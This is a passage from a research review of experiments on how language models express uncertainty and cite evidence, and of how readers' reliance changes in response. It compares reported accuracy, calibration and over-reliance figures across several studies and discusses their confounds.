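The marker became only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The published averages imply that the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from about 46% to 82%, while the share of right answers with one rose from about 3% to 36%. The difference between the two grew only from 43 to 46 percentage points. A reader who checked every marked answer would catch many more errors but also check many more correct answers.

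### Training a model to state its confidence

Guo and colleagues separately trained a model to write a confidence figure after its answer, using a reward based on the Brier score. Accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%, while expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049. Formatting can't explain much of these changes, since at least 99.6% of responses had a readable confidence figure both before and after training.

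Training lowered the average stated confidence from 87% to 40% and widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. Before training, confidence averaged about 93% on right answers and 84% on wrong ones, a gap of nine points. Afterwards, the gap was between 15 and 36 points, depending on the question set. The exact improvement in calibration is uncertain because two of the paper's tables report the same accuracy of 27.4% on 500 questions but different expected calibration errors, 0.036 and 0.133. Both are far below the corresponding figures for the untrained model.

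The paper also includes a nearly direct test of a disclosure prompt. On 2,500 questions, the untrained model's answers exactly matched the reference 25.9% of the time. This fell to 21.8% when the model was prompted to state its confidence and to 20.5% when it was prompted to use uncertainty markers, even though both prompted versions could look up evidence when the model expressed doubt. They did so for 13.1% and 3.5% of questions, respectively.

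Missing answer lines probably account for some of the drop. With the marker prompt, accuracy on TriviaQA was 34.8%, close to the 36.2% in the earlier experiment, where 28% of responses had no answer line. Exact-match scoring also rejects correct answers that contain extra words. The result suggests that additional instructions can disrupt a small model's answers, but it doesn't show that reasoning about uncertainty reduced the model's knowledge.

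### Confidence in each claim of a long answer

A single confidence figure isn't very useful for a biography with 30 claims, some well known and others guesses. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about a question, list the separate claims to include in its answer, and attach a confidence to each.

They did this in stages. The model first learned the format from examples, then to keep its claims relevant and checkable. For the confidence stage, a larger model revised the confidence figures and the reasoning behind them while leaving the claims unchanged, and the model learned to prefer the revised version. The last stage rewarded correct claims. The table gives the share of claims that were correct and the AUROC of the confidence figures on two sets of questions that call for long answers:

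| Model | LongFact accuracy | LongFact AUROC | Biography accuracy | Biography AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.5% | 0.591 | 45.7% | 0.691 |
| After learning the format | 85.1% | 0.655 | 51.5% | 0.620 |
| After training for relevant, checkable claims | 83.7% | 0.598 | 49.2% | 0.618 |
| After confidence training | 89.8% | 0.656 | 64.7% | 0.688 |
| After accuracy training | 90.2% | 0.669 | 65.9% | 0.676 |

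The first increase in accuracy, which accounts for 10.6 of the 15.7 points gained on LongFact, coincides with a change in measurement. Separate software extracted claims from the original model's finished text, while the trained versions listed their own claims. A comparison starting from the third row is fairer because the format stays the same from there on. From that row, accuracy rose by 6.5 points on LongFact and 16.7 on Biography.

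Most of the Biography gain came from confidence training, even though the two responses in each training pair made the same claims. Liu and Wang suggest that aligning confidence with correctness also improves factual writing. Alternatively, the model may have learned to leave out claims it doubted, which would raise the share of correct claims, just as declining hard questions raises accuracy on the questions a model does answer.

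The final stage directly rewards such omissions. A correct claim adds 0.4 points and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. Liu and Wang checked for lost content on a separate dataset with reference lists of facts, and report that the model still covered about as many of those facts as the original model. They didn't run this check on the biographies, where accuracy rose most.

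Another comparison suggests that accuracy can improve without useful confidence figures. When Liu and Wang rewarded accuracy and calibration together, the model reached 83.9% accuracy on a third question set, close to the 84.4% from training in stages. But about 95% of its confidence figures were above 0.9, and its AUROC was 0.620, compared with 0.667 for staged training. Readers would have had less indication of which claims to check.

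### Asking for a quotation

dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Confidence Estimates using Extractive Rationales for Classification*, tested a prompt closer to evidence labelling. Four models sorted 3,000 tweets about disasters into five categories, such as sympathy or rescue efforts. The baseline prompt asked only for the category and a confidence figure. Two others also asked for words from the tweet that supported the choice, either before or after the category.

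| Model | Category only | Quotation first | Category first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88.4% | 88.8% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o | 91.1% | 91.6% | 92.2% |

dela Cruz and colleagues treat these accuracies as comparable and don't test the differences. The largest is 36 more correct tweets for GPT-4o mini. McNemar's test would find that significant unless the prompt had changed the verdict on more than about 340 tweets, so a small real gain is plausible. If so, finding evidence before deciding probably wasn't the cause, because accuracy was higher when the model chose the category first and quoted afterwards. The instruction itself may have made the difference, and a care-only prompt might have done the same.

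The quotations also improved calibration. When GPT-4o mini gave its confidence in a separate step, ECE was 0.069 without a quotation, 0.035 with the quotation requested first, and 0.039 with it requested second. Llama 3.1 8B improved by less than 0.01 in the same test.

To find out whether any quotation would do, the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini's quotations with irrelevant text before asking for its confidence, a control much like shuffling labels:

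| Text shown with the category | ECE, quotation first | ECE, category first |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own quotation | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| A quotation chosen for a different task | 0.048 | 0.053 |
| Random words from the tweet | 0.074 | 0.059 |

The content of the quotation therefore affects confidence. It is less clear whether it helps the model give lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its correct ones. Irrelevant text lowered confidence, which can by itself raise expected calibration error (ECE) on an easy task, and all the reported measures are variants of calibration error.

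The task also suited the method. The researchers dropped two categories, other relevant information and tweets unrelated to humanitarian needs, after finding that models tended to quote the entire tweet. More importantly, each tweet contains the evidence for its own category, while a model answering a factual question from memory has no text to quote.

### The missing test of evidence labels

No published experiment appears to have compared a model's accuracy with and without a prompt to label the evidence for each claim. The quotation study comes closest, but it covers one classification task, and its labels are extracts from the input. Studies of citations and evidence grades test whether the labels are right, not whether writing them changes the answers. There is therefore no direct experimental evidence that evidence labels reduce errors or that they make no difference.

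These experiments also don't include any frontier models from 2026. The most capable models they test are from the same generation as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Artificial Analysis and Kalai and colleagues have tested newer models, but they didn't compare baseline answers with answers to prompts that request hedges or labels.

Newer models probably leave out the answer line less often than Llama 3.1 8B did, so a disclosure prompt may disrupt their formatting less. Asking them to hedge may also help less if their training already makes them hedge. Both predictions still need to be tested by running the comparison on newer models.

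The table below brings the results together. Faithfulness is the change in cMFG, and accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Study and comparison | Accuracy | Calibration of stated confidence | Faithfulness | Confounds controlled | Confounds remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: simple prompts against none | No tabulated comparison | Not measured | +0.06 to +0.08 on average | Same questions, four wordings, few declined questions | Uniform hedging, prompt length |
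| Liu and colleagues: metacognitive prompts against a simple one | +1.3 on average (−4 to +8) | Not measured | +0.14 on average | Same questions, 20 wordings | Uniform hedging, prompt length, phrases shared with the judge |
| Guo and colleagues: confidence or marker prompt against none, without training | −4.1 and −5.4 | No matching baseline | Not measured | Same questions | Answer format, access to retrieved evidence |
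| Guo and colleagues: training to use a marker | +10.9, or about −1.5 on completed answers | Not applicable | Not measured | Several question sets | Completed answers, practice on similar questions |
| Guo and colleagues: training to state confidence | +1.3 | ECE down from 0.383 to 0.049 | Not measured | Nearly all responses readable before and after | Effects of training unrelated to confidence |
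| Liu and Wang: confidence and accuracy training, with the claim format held fixed | +6.5 on LongFact, +16.7 on Biography | AUROC up by 0.071 and 0.058 | Not measured | Method of listing claims | Omitted claims, especially on Biography |
| dela Cruz and colleagues: quotation against category only | +0.4 to +1.2 for two GPT models | ECE down by 0.004 to 0.034 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B | Not measured | Irrelevant quotations, for confidence only | Prompt length, general request for care |

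## How readers respond to stated uncertainty and evidence labels

To test whether stated uncertainty and evidence labels improve readers' decisions, a researcher randomly assigns readers to see answers with or without this information, then records what each group does with the answers.

### Wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected

A reader who accepts a wrong answer is over-relying on the model, and one who rejects a right answer is under-relying on it. The researcher should count these mistakes separately, because a hedge that prevents one may cause the other. Suppose readers see 100 answers, of which 80 are right (the numbers are made up):

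| | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 92 | 16 | 4 | 80 |
| Hedges mostly on wrong answers | 82 | 8 | 6 | 86 |
| Hedges scattered at random | 82 | 14 | 12 | 74 |

Both kinds of hedging make readers accept ten fewer answers, so readers would probably report less trust in the model either way. But their decisions improve with one kind and get worse with the other, so a trust rating alone can't show whether disclosure helped.

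Ratings of helpfulness have the same limitation. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that explains a model's uncertainty by pointing to conflicts in the evidence. People rated these explanations as more helpful than those from a simpler prompt, but the ratings don't show that the explanations would help people reach better verdicts. The students who preferred the metacognitive answers in *MetaFaith* were also judging the wording rather than using the answers to make decisions.

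*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) measures over-reliance in open-ended tasks, where people don't simply accept or reject an answer. The researchers planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's responses and checked how much these influenced the work users handed in.

### Hedges in medical answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 404 people in the United States. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources, including the internet. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from real Microsoft Copilot responses, and four of the eight were right.

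One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, the researchers added a hedge to half of the answers, chosen at random. The hedges were either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The rest of the text stayed the same.

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
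| Participant's answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Participant's answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Desire to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine points, a statistically significant gain. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain that wasn't significant. The difference between the two kinds of hedge wasn't significant either, so the experiment is weak evidence that first-person hedges work better. Of the three groups with the AI, the one that made the best decisions was the least keen to use it, which illustrates the problem with trust ratings.

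The group without the AI is a useful comparison because people can reach the same wrong answer on their own. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges gave the same answer 67% of the time, but people who never saw the AI's answers did so about 35% of the time. People without the AI did slightly better overall than any group with it, probably because most of them searched the internet and the AI was right only half the time.

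In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. Their estimates imply these rates of over-reliance and under-reliance:

| | Wrong answers accepted, no hedge | Wrong answers accepted, hedged | Right answers rejected, no hedge | Right answers rejected, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 56.4% | 48.0% | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal group | 67.2% | 52.0% | 5.2% | 16.9% |

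Both kinds of hedge reduced over-reliance more than they increased under-reliance. Whether hedging helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. If both mistakes are equally bad, these estimates imply that adding impersonal hedges at random helps only when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the limit is about 74%. The estimates are imprecise, so these limits are rough.

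Hedging only the answers most likely to be wrong would lead readers to reject fewer right answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and readers react as they did to the impersonal hedges. Hedging every answer would stop readers from accepting between one and two wrong answers but make them reject ten or eleven right ones. Hedging the ten wrong answers and only ten of the right ones would prevent just as many wrong acceptances and cause readers to reject about one right answer.

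### One score, a diagram or coloured words

A follow-up study found no such gain in accuracy. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions from the same source, with answers from GPT-4o mini. Again, half the answers were right. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw the same answers with a single uncertainty score, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or highlighting that was redder for words with lower token probabilities.

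| | Accepted when the AI was right | Accepted when the AI was wrong | Participant's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Single score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Diagram of the argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, by about the same amount whether its answer was right or wrong. The differences in accuracy weren't significant. The diagram also seems to have discouraged checking, as participants opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without uncertainty information. The size of that drop is unclear because the paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers are both below 32%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources, but it didn't significantly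 improve their accuracy.

These results don't contradict the earlier experiment. Villavicencio and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a doubling of the odds of a correct answer, but first-person hedges had raised those odds by only about half in the earlier experiment. They also showed readers scores and colours instead of hedges, and deliberately kept the overconfident scores that current methods produce.

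### What models know and what readers think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how closely readers' confidence in a model's answers matches the model's own. They asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that the model's answer was correct. They then compared those estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from token probabilities that participants never saw.

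| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the model's token probabilities separated them fairly well. Readers' estimates were also less well calibrated than those probabilities, and were mostly too high on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of that overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure of, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, probably less often than readers expected.

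In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's confidence. Readers gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, to simulate a model that hedges accurately. The calibration and AUROC of readers' estimates improved.

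However, readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Participants knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. A reader who knows that an answer is doubtful still may not know which of the other three options is correct. In the medical experiments, rejecting a wrong "yes" gave the right answer, and people could look things up. A test of a disclosure prompt should therefore let readers check or decline an answer if they could do so in ordinary use.

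Longer explanations by themselves made readers more confident in answers, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations, 34 for short ones, and about 9 for responses with only the answer and a hedge. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the hedge. If a disclosure prompt makes a model explain its doubts at length, the extra text could therefore raise readers' confidence while the hedge lowers it. A researcher can separate the two effects by showing another group baseline answers lengthened to match the hedged ones.

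### The same phrase, different probabilities

A well-calibrated model can also mislead if its readers interpret a phrase differently from the way the model uses it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
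| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied far more on one of the phrases "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" than on the other, though the two seem to mean nearly the same thing. With "pretty sure", they were almost evenly split on whether to rely on it. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little.

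Such phrases can rank differently in a model's answers than they do for people. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the mean probability that goes with each phrase in GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions. The mean is 1.00 for "pretty sure", 0.71 for "I think" and 0.68 for "almost certain". People would hardly expect "almost certain" to rank below "I think", and respondents in the survey behind the *MetaFaith* phrase list took "almost certain" to mean 92%. Four of the phrases have a mean of exactly 1, so some were probably rare and their means may be unreliable.

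Suppose a model writes "almost certain" on answers that are right 68% of the time. A reader who knows this can interpret the phrase correctly, but one who takes it to mean 92%, and acts on anything above 80%, will act on all of these answers and be wrong about a third of the time. Stating the 68% alongside the phrase would make its meaning clear, although Kim and colleagues note that people often misread numerical probabilities too.

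### Links that readers don't open

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that links to sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. The researchers expected no such benefit from irrelevant sources or broken links.

Bad links may make an answer look more trustworthy. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed search answers on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules to 4,927 people, a representative sample of American adults. References raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid or invented references did so as much as valid ones. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found instead that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. The results may differ because a random citation can look irrelevant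 at a glance, while a reader may have to open an invented link to discover the problem. In the second experiment, people trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

Many readers don't open links. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who had the AI said they had used its linked sources for roughly two-thirds of the questions, but they clicked a link for only about one-third. One participant said they assumed the AI was right if a link's title agreed with it. A link can serve as an evidence label even for readers who don't check whether it supports the answer.

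Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting of the model's confidence. The highlighting lowered trust both when it marked only low-confidence passages and when it marked high-confidence ones as well. No group saw only high-confidence passages marked, so the experiment can't show whether a positive label alone would raise trust. The main outcomes were ratings, so the experiment also doesn't show whether people made better or worse decisions.

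### Claims without a label

Labels for the strength of evidence have a longer history in health communication. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,140 Americans in total. Participants saw an infographic about eye protection against COVID-19 that described the evidence as high or low quality or, in some versions, gave no rating.

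In the first experiment, average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.11 with the "low" label and 4.74 with the "high" label. People who saw the "low" label also thought eye protection was less effective and were less inclined to wear it. Compared with no label, "low" reduced trust, while "high" made no significant difference. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people treat unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality. The results suggest that "low" labels affect readers more than "high" ones do, though the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that a "high" label and no label have the same effect.

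If the same applies to AI answers, a model that labels only some of its claims might lead readers to assume that the rest are sound. The closest evidence is the medical experiment with hedges, which doesn't show this effect. The impersonal group accepted 67.2% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, almost the same as the 67.0% accepted by the group that saw no hedges. The first-person group accepted only 56.4%, so those hedges may have made people warier of the unhedged answers too. But the experiment didn't test missing evidence labels, which may affect readers differently. A direct test would compare how readers judge the same unlabelled claim in an answer with no labels and in an answer that labels its other claims.

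### Repeated warnings

Frequent hedges may lose their effect as readers get used to them. The experiments on hedges and uncertainty displays can't show whether this happens, because each person saw eight to 40 answers in a single session. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a fixed disclaimer among other measures and acknowledges that the disclaimer's effect might not last.

*Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers over several days as they used an AI decision aid rather than a chatbot. Drivers who received estimates as ranges trusted the aid more before using it, averaging 4.18 compared with 3.34. The difference was no longer significant in daily surveys (3.52 and 3.16) or at the end (3.52 and 3.59). First reactions may be a poor guide to later ones, although many drivers dropped out and the scores measured trust, not whether people still noticed the ranges.

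How readers explain a warning may also affect whether they heed it. Of the 186 people who saw hedges in the medical experiment, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer properly, for instance because its sources conflicted. A few thought the hedges were meant to avoid blame, which could be a reason to ignore them. A longer experiment could give people several hundred answers over a few weeks and compare how often they accept hedged wrong answers at the beginning and at the end.
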